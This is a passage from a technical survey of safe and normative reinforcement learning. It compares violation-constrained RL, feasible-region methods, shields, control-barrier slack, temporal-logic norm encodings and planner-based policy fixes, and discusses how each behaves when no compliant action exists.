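The evidence for this method comes mostly from models that make predictions, not from agents that act. For example, *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits a forecast's error at each future time step, and uses the method because there may be no model that meets every limit if the limits are too strict.

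### Counting every step's violation

Relaxed limits still apply to averages, so a cheap step can make up for an expensive one. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, rule this out. Each state s has a cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold τ. The total violation over K episodes of H steps each is

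C(K) = Σₖ Σₕ max(0, c(s) − τ)

where s is the state the agent is in at step h of episode k. Steps below the threshold count as zero. If τ is 0.2, an episode with costs of 0.9, 0 and 0 has a violation of 0.7, although its average cost is only 0.3.

Xiong and colleagues allow for states that have no safe action. Their algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find the *potentially unsafe* ones. A state is potentially unsafe at step h if it is unsafe, or if every action has some chance of leading to a state that is potentially unsafe at step h + 1. In the other states, the agent considers only actions that cannot lead to a potentially unsafe state. The agent does not know the costs or the transitions at first, so it starts by treating every action as safe and corrects this as it learns.

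With a probability of at least 1 − p, where the designer chooses p, the total violation is at most of the order of

√(ST) + S²AH²

ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T = HK the total number of steps. The violation per step therefore tends to zero over time. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount g, the bound improves to S/g + S²AH², which hardly grows with T at all.

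These bounds can take a long time to become useful. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps per episode, S²AH² is 125 million. Since a step's violation is never more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has taken more than about 125 million steps.

The bounds also assume that the start state is not potentially unsafe, which means that some policy never enters an unsafe state. So the method allows for states with no safe action but assumes that the agent can avoid them all. If the agent cannot, every policy has some chance of a violation in each episode, and the expected number of violations grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

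In a potentially unsafe state, the algorithm ignores costs and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If we count dangerous areas as unsafe, the merchant's home is potentially unsafe, because every route crosses one. The merchant would choose its route to the first area by reward alone, and it would fight when bandits attacked there. After leaving that area, it would have a safe route again and would avoid the second one. Neufeld's merchant behaved in much the same way when every non-compliant action carried an equal penalty.

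*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) describes an agent that, with high probability, satisfies its constraint at every step, even while it learns. The paper defines a state as unsafe if every action might break the constraint, which is close to the definition of a deadlock. To avoid unsafe states, the agent needs to know which states each action can lead to and to start with a set of safe states and actions. Because the method works by avoiding unsafe states, it offers no guidance to an agent that is already in one.

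### Feasible regions

For an agent that cannot avoid every violation, a better objective is to keep future violations small. Let h(s) measure how badly state s violates the constraint, with values of zero or less for states that comply. The value function for the worst future violation is

V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s

The maximum is the worst violation along the agent's path, and the minimum is taken over policies to make that violation as mild as possible. The *feasible region* is the set of states where V(s) ≤ 0, from which the agent can comply at every future step. The merchant's home is outside this region, even though the merchant is not yet in deadlock there.

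Inside the feasible region, the agent therefore maximises reward while staying in the region. Outside it, the agent ignores reward and minimises the worst future violation.

An agent that minimizes its worst violation may choose a path with a larger total violation. Suppose one path has five violations of size 1 and another has a single violation of size 2. The agent takes the first path because its worst violation is smaller, even though its violations total 5 rather than 2.

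*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses these objectives in a method called FOCAL. The method is *offline*, so the agent learns only from recorded data. FOCAL trains one estimate of future reward and another of the worst future violation. Training pushes the policy towards higher reward in states that appear feasible and towards lower violation in states that appear infeasible. In both cases, it keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

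To choose an action, the agent generates several candidates (16 in one set of tests) and takes the most rewarding one that appears feasible. If none appears feasible, it takes the one with the lowest estimated violation.

That last rule is less helpful than it sounds, because FOCAL's violation signal h(s) is −1 if a state has no cost and 25 if it has any, so a minor violation counts as much as a serious one. The worst violation along a path also includes the current state. If the agent is already violating the constraint, the exact value is therefore 25 whatever it does next. For the merchant in a dangerous area, unloading, fighting and running away would all have the same value. Any differences between the agent's estimates would be errors, and it would choose its action based on them.

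Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 simulated tasks in three groups, and compared it with several earlier methods. Only FISOR, which also uses feasible regions, matched FOCAL in keeping the average cost within the limit on every task. In this table, a cost of 1 equals the limit, and rewards are relative to the best and worst episodes in the data:

| Task group | Reward, FOCAL | Reward, FISOR | Cost, FOCAL | Cost, FISOR |
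|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR in two groups, but on the driving tasks it had nearly three times the cost for about the same reward. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR took about 18 seconds.

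Agents that stayed within the limit could still have violated constraints. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the limit was a total cost of 10 per episode, so FOCAL's average of 0.39 corresponds to a cost of 3.9. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the tests measure average cost per episode, not safety in each state.

The averages also hide differences between training runs. On one navigation task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit. The results do not show separately how the agents behaved in infeasible states.

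### Training on the size of the violation

Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a signal that distinguishes small violations from large ones. In their problems, constraints written as formulas define which actions the agent may take, for example by limiting the combined force on a robot's joints. The signal, CV(a, s), is the total amount by which action a violates these constraints in state s, and it is zero if the action complies.

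They train a generator that turns random numbers into actions. The training target gives each action a probability proportional to

e^(−1000 · CV(a, s))

This target gives all compliant actions the same probability and noncompliant actions a probability that falls steeply as the violation grows. The agent then learns its task by choosing the generator's numeric inputs. If an action still breaks a formula, a correction step replaces it with the nearest compliant one.

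The table compares the method with the best of four earlier ones on some of the tasks. For the robot tasks, it shows the percentage of training steps on which an action needed correcting. For the spaceship tasks, the agent had to learn the constraints from experience, and the table shows the percentage of violations that remained after correction:

| Task | New method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
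| Robot arm, irregular limits | 0.01 | 24.79 |
| Hopping robot, irregular limits | 2.18 | 32.29 |
| Robot arm, simple limit | 1.70 | 0.03 |
| Spaceship in a corridor | 12.06 | 23.71 |
| Spaceship in an arena | 10.78 | 13.60 |

The new method had the fewest violations on six of the eight robot tasks. It earned about as much reward as the earlier methods on those tasks, and more on both spaceship tasks. The spaceship still violated its constraints fairly often, partly because the correction step relied on an approximate model of how actions affect the next state. Brahmanage and colleagues do not report how many of these violations happened in states where a safe action was available.

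They also did not test what happens when every action breaks a formula, but the training target strongly favors smaller violations in that case. If one action breaks the formulas by 0.20 and another by 0.21, the target makes the first about 22,000 times as likely. A well-trained generator would mostly produce actions close to the least-violating one. The correction step would fail, however, because no compliant action would exist to replace them.

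## Shields and policy fixes when no action is safe

A *shield* is a component that blocks unsafe actions. It is meant to keep the agent out of states where no compliant action exists. Its designer works out in advance the set of states from which the agent can avoid violations forever, and the shield blocks every action that leads out of that set.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, require the designer to supply a specification in linear temporal logic of what must never happen, and an *abstraction*, which is a coarse model of what the environment may do after each action. The abstraction needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the environment can actually do.

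Their example is a controller that opens and closes the valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

A program builds the shield as follows:

1. It combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. In each round the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction, and the agent replies with an action. The agent loses if it breaks a rule.
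2. It starts with all the game states where every rule is still intact. It then removes each state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no good reply, because every reply breaks a rule or leads to a state already removed.
3. It repeats the removal until nothing changes. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
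4. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the agent can win from most of them. The resulting shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again.

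Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction would then have a chance of forcing a violation.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In the second case, the agent may credit the replacement's reward to the unsafe action it chose. It then never learns to avoid that action, so the designer has to leave the shield in place after training.

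### What can leave the shield with no safe action

The list of safe actions is never empty if the abstraction is correct and the agent starts in the winning region. In every state of the region, the agent has at least one reply to each move of the environment that keeps it in the region. That reply leads to another state in the region, where the same is true.

Neufeld's supervisor has no such guarantee because it checks only the current step. A shield with a map would have kept the self-driving car out of the one-way street that led to the private road.

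The guarantee fails if the agent starts outside the winning region. Suppose the tank holds 98 litres when the shield is switched on, and somebody has just opened the valve. Leaving it open could make the tank overflow, and closing it would break the three-second rule, so the shield blocks both actions.

A norm added later can have the same effect. If an engineer lowers the permitted maximum to 50 litres while the tank holds 80, the agent is in violation before it does anything. A milder change can also put the current state outside the new winning region, and the program has to solve the game again to check whether it has.

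If the norms conflict badly enough, there is no winning region. Suppose the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds. Opening it would risk an overflow even with only 1 litre in the tank, and leaving it closed could run the tank dry. Each rule is reasonable alone, but the agent cannot guarantee all of them from any state. The designer at least learns this before the agent runs. The pacifist merchant has a similar problem because its home lies outside the winning region, so no shield can guarantee its norms.

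A wrong abstraction has the opposite effect, because the shield stops restricting the agent once the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won in that case, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If a burst pipe let 5 litres per second into the tank, the game would count as won and the shield would allow every action from then on.

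A working shield permits no violations, so it has none to report. Alshiekh and colleagues do not describe a record for cases when the shield fails, but one would be easy to add. An empty list of safe actions could trigger a violation report like the normative supervisor's, and a move to an already-won state could trigger an alarm that the model is wrong.

### Limits on risk

In many environments every action carries some risk, so the winning region is empty even though some actions are much safer than others. A shield can still block the riskier actions if it sets its threshold relative to the highest available probability of staying safe. The safest action always passes, so the shield never blocks everything. Suppose the agent has three actions with safety probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. A fixed threshold of 0.9 blocks all three. If the shield instead requires at least 0.8 times the highest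 probability, the threshold is 0.48 and the first two actions remain.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold, but they compare probabilities of violation. Let v(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action a. The shield allows a if

δ · v(a) ≤ min v(a′)

where the minimum runs over all available actions and the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 all of them do. In the example the violation probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. With δ = 0.8, the second action only just passes, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

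The two relative rules agree here, but they come apart when the risks are very low or very high:

| Safety probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 0.8 of the best safety | Jansen's rule, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.998, 0.95 | all | all | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | none | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0 | none | 1 | all |
| 0, 0, 0 | none | all | all |

Jansen's rule is sensibly strict when a nearly safe action exists, but it becomes lenient when every action is dangerous. In the third row, it allows an action that is certain to cause a violation. In the last row, every action is certain to cause a violation, so neither relative rule distinguishes between the actions. The agent then chooses by reward, as Neufeld's merchant did when it fought the bandits.

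Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield adds no deadlocks, meaning states with no permitted action, but it can still lead the agent into a normative deadlock. They also acknowledge that v(a) assumes the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that keeps taking merely acceptable actions may run a much higher risk. A fixed threshold based on the worst later choices would hold whatever the agent did later, but it can block every action.

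They tested the shield on Pac-Man with the goal of not getting caught by ghosts. They first estimated how ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. A *model checker*, a program that computes the probability that a model breaks a specification, then calculated the risk of each move over the next ten steps. Leaving the food pellets out of the model cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹², because only the ghosts matter for safety. The largest maze still took nearly six hours. These are the averages over 300 training games:

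| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −359.6 | 535.3 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −195.6 | 253.9 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −220.8 | −40.5 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129.3 | 339.9 |

The shield helped most with one ghost. Three or four ghosts can encircle Pac-Man, and looking ten steps ahead was not enough to prevent it. Looking further ahead would not necessarily help. Jansen and colleagues note that in their examples, the probability of a violation is often 1 when there is no time limit. If it were 1 for every action, their rule would allow every action.

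In a second test, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse where other forklifts were moving. It finished 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% with a shield that covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. This avoids the paralysis that the stricter norms caused in vegan Pac-Man, but a stuck agent then takes greater risks even if a safer way forward exists.

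The shield stores the risk of every move in a table, which would make a useful violation report. A reader could see that the agent took a move with a 50% risk when the safest move had a 40% risk. The demonstration videos colour each available move green, orange or red by risk, but Jansen and colleagues do not describe keeping any record.

### Changing the odds instead of blocking

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses no thresholds. Its shield makes the policy safer by multiplying the probability of each action by the chance that it is safe, then rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1. If the original policy chose equally among actions with safety probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the shielded policy would choose them 46%, 38% and 15% of the time. The chance of staying safe would rise from 0.43 to 0.50.

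A probabilistic logic shield also suits an agent with unreliable sensors, because it can work with a 30% chance that a pedestrian is there, whereas the normative supervisor needs definite facts.

But the agent still sometimes takes dangerous actions. In the example, it takes the most dangerous one about one time in seven, although always taking the safest would give it a 0.60 chance of staying safe. If every action were certain to cause a violation, all the products would be zero and could not be rescaled into probabilities.

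### Slack in continuous control

Robots and cars choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to brake. A *safety filter* takes the action u₀ that the policy proposes and finds the nearest action u that meets a safety constraint. Engineers often write the constraint with a *control barrier function*, which is positive in safe states. The constraint limits how fast the function may fall as it approaches zero. If the brakes are too weak to meet the constraint, the filter has no solution.

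The usual remedy is a *slack variable* ξ, which lets the filter violate the constraint at a price. If g(s, u) ≥ 0 means that action u is safe in state s, the filter minimises

(u − u₀)² + ρξ², subject to g(s, u) ≥ −ξ and ξ ≥ 0

where the designer chooses ρ. The slack ξ is then the size of the violation.

Suppose a car must brake at 8 m/s² to avoid a collision, but its brakes can reach only 6 m/s² and its policy proposes not braking at all. With ρ = 1, the filter brakes at 4 m/s², which leaves a shortfall of 4 m/s², because braking harder would depart too far from the policy's proposal. The filter brakes as hard as it can only if ρ is at least 3. Slack therefore guarantees a solution, but that solution may not be the least-violating action.

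As with relaxed limits on expected cost, a squared penalty makes the filter violate constraints it could meet. If braking at 5 m/s² were enough, the filter with ρ = 3 would brake at only 3.75 m/s². A linear penalty, ρξ, avoids this if ρ is large enough; 12 or more works in both cases here.

The filter computes the slack ξ at each step, so a designer can save it as a simple record. A positive value may mean that the car had no safe action or only that the penalty was too low. Slack also has no clear meaning for norms that an agent either follows or breaks, such as a ban on opening a patient's file.

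### Why a single formula is not enough for norms

Shields need a specification in temporal logic, and most norms don't come in that form. In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far such formulas can represent norms. They first proved that no formula can stand for an obligation itself:

1. Suppose a formula φ meant "p is obligatory when q" and were true of exactly the paths that comply with this obligation.
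2. Its negation, ¬φ, would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission.
3. No path can violate a permission, so ¬φ would be true of every path.
4. On any path that complies with the obligation, φ and ¬φ would both be true, which is a contradiction.

Formulas still have a more modest use, describing the paths that comply. For an obligation to do p whenever q holds, the formula is G(q → p), where G means "always". Exceptions go into the condition. If p is obligatory except when r holds, the formula is G(¬r → p).

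Writing such a formula by hand for a whole normative system is tedious, so Neufeld and colleagues derive it automatically. Like the normative filter, their program goes through every combination of labels. It uses SPINdle to check whether each combination leaves an obligation unmet, and if one does, the formula forbids any state with those labels.

That check alone would forbid being at a red light, because the duty to stop is unmet until the agent stops. A second algorithm therefore tries each action in each state. If an action makes a forbidden state compliant, the formula requires that action instead of forbidding the state. If an action breaks a norm in an otherwise compliant state, such as drinking while driving, the formula forbids the action there. The running time grows exponentially with the number of labels, but the program runs only once, before training.

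This method handles constitutive norms, permissions and ranked conflicts well, because SPINdle resolves them before the formula exists. It has more trouble with actions because the formula can refer only to labels of states. Neufeld and colleagues therefore describe an action by the labels before and after it. For a merchant forbidden to cut down trees, "extract wood" becomes "at a tree now, at wood next". But walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell with wood on the ground produces the same labels, so the formula forbids the walk too.

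The second algorithm, as printed, also mishandles states where there are several ways to comply. It requires the first compliant action it finds and then stops treating the state as forbidden, so it never adds the others as alternatives. If unloading and singing both counted as negotiating, the formula would require whichever the program checked first.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are the most serious difficulty. Shields use *safety specifications*, and once a path violates one, nothing later can repair the violation. After the pacifist merchant steps into a dangerous area, every possible future violates the specification, so a shield treats unloading and fighting as equally bad.

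The designer can drop the ban on dangerous areas and keep only the duty to negotiate. The formula is then

G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty))

where X means "at the next step" and "empty" refers to the merchant's inventory. This is the compensatory reading, which lets the merchant cross both dangerous areas. The formula also has an odd side effect, because a merchant with nothing to hand over breaks it just by being in danger.

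A similar problem arises when norms conflict and none outranks the others. The formula can forbid getting into such a conflict, like that of the person expected both at work and at a birthday party, but it doesn't help someone who is already in one. Minimum-violation planning and restraining bolts avoid this problem by giving each norm its own formula and penalty, so an agent that breaks one norm still has a reason to follow the others.

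Neufeld and colleagues picked the most rewarding compliant paths by hand, because the software they planned to use to run their formulas as shields was still under development. These paths matched the supervisor's behaviour for the merchant that protects trees but not for the pacifist merchant.

### Repairing a policy after a violation

A designer may also discover a missing norm only after the agent has broken it. For example, a self-driving car might obey every traffic law but overtake cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining takes time, and the car needs to keep driving meanwhile. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) proposes a *policy fix*, a new policy that minimises further violations and otherwise stays as close as possible to the trained one.

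If the agent breaks a norm at time t, the fix is the policy π′ with the lowest value of

max over σ of Σ p(sₜ′, t′), summed over all times t′ after t

Here σ runs over the paths that can result from π′, and p is the penalty for violating the norm in a given state at a given time. The fix is the policy with the smallest worst-case total penalty. If several policies tie, the fix is the one that departs least from the trained agent's ranking of actions.

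Planning for the whole future would take far too long, so the planner looks only k steps ahead and usually makes a new plan after each step. It needs the agent's ranking of actions, the norms with their penalties, and a model of what can happen, written as an answer set program. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, it needs no transition probabilities, but it covers only norms that apply at every moment. Adam and Eiter consider answer set programming well suited to contrary-to-duty obligations, but their experiments include none.

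The program has one part that proposes a sequence of actions and another that checks the sequence against everything the environment might do. If no sequence is safe in every case, the program can mark steps as bad for a penalty and keep their number low.

Adam and Eiter demonstrate this with a game in which a gardener crosses a grid to reach a target. The gardener kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters, and the new norm forbids killing. Plants stay still and frogs move at random. In the sample program, avoiding a possible frog death has the highest priority, sparing plants comes next, and the trained policy's preferences come last. The gardener would therefore kill a plant for certain rather than take any risk of killing a frog. Planning for the worst case makes such choices likely, just as a strict ranking kept the self-driving car in its garage.

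### How much planning ahead helps

To save time, the planner considers only a window around the agent. In this table, r is the radius of the window and k the number of steps in the plan. The figures are averages for grids of 100 by 100 cells:

| Setting | Plants killed, grid without frogs | Plants killed, grid with frogs | Frogs killed | Time per step with frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 11.2 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 47 ms |
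| r = 3, k = 1 | 6.0 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 284 ms |
| r = 3, k = 4 | 3.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 469 ms |
| r = 3, k = 6 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1,438 ms |
| r = 5, k = 6 | 2.7 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6,528 ms |

Adam and Eiter point out that their planner with k = 1 amounts to Neufeld's supervisor. Planning further ahead, with k = 4, prevents close to half of the deaths that remain under the supervisor. Larger settings add little. With frogs, the largest setting took more than four times as long as r = 3, k = 6 and did no better.

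The size of the window may explain part of this. Adam and Eiter note that nothing outside it can matter for the next r/2 steps, since the gardener and a frog can each move one cell per step. With r = 5, that is only two full steps, so a frog from outside the window can spoil a six-step plan. The test also used only ten grids of each type, too few to tell the best settings apart. The results don't show how many of the remaining deaths were avoidable.

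The planner must be fast to be useful in an emergency. A natural way to encode whether the gardener and a frog share a column needs a rule for every pair of positions, or 100 million rules per time step on this grid. Storing rows and columns separately reduces this to 10,000. The agent can also carry out two steps of each plan before replanning, which halves the average time and causes few extra deaths.

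On vegan Pac-Man, Adam and Eiter ran 1,000 games for each setting. These results come from a maze with four ghosts:

| Setting | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 2.28 | 81% | 2581 |
| r = 5, k = 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2023 |
| r = 5, k = 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2212 |

Planning six steps ahead prevented two thirds of the violations that remained at k = 1, and Pac-Man won more games than it did without any norms. The average planning time stayed within 54 milliseconds. These results are the clearest evidence that an agent can avoid many deadlocks without retraining by looking a few steps ahead.

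The third experiment includes states where violations are unavoidable. A network router keeps copies of recent data packages in a cache with room for 18. The norms forbid keeping news for more than 10 time steps and deleting government data less than 20 time steps old. Across five simulated scenarios, planning three steps ahead cut violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370. In four scenarios, it also eliminated violations of the government data norm. In the fifth, so much government data arrived that it filled the cache, and violations of that norm fell only from 95 to 88.

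Adam and Eiter used a version of the fix that weighs penalties against expected reward, because an agent that must avoid every violation can get stuck. In the gardener game, they also penalised plans that return to an earlier state, so the gardener could not avoid killing by walking in circles.

They describe their approach as transparent but do not include a violation report. The planner already produces much of what a report would need. It computes a cost for its chosen plan, and a separate cost for violations would show when the plan was predicted to break a norm. An engineer could save this figure with the state and the plan. This record would not prove that compliance was impossible, because the planner assumes the worst case and looks only a few steps ahead.

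### Teaching the fix to a neural network

A planner that intervenes at every move is meant to be used only until the agent has learned the new norm. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) extend the work to agents with neural networks and teach them ethical norms "on the fly". In a conference abstract, Lopez-Miguel describes the method as bringing rules into a neural policy through reinforcement learning from demonstrations, where the agent learns from examples of the behaviour that the rules call for.

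Once the network has learned the behaviour, it can act without waiting for a planner. But like Scheutz and Little's agent, it could not learn from demonstrations alone which of the demonstrated actions were violations. The designer would have to label those actions, or keep a supervisor to check the network's choices afterwards.

The same abstract describes a separate method that extracts rules from a trained policy, generalises them and tests which ones improve the agent's performance when enforced. If enforcing a general rule helps, the policy had not fully learned it. Such a rule gives the designer an explanation of a weakness in the whole policy, whereas a violation report covers a single decision.
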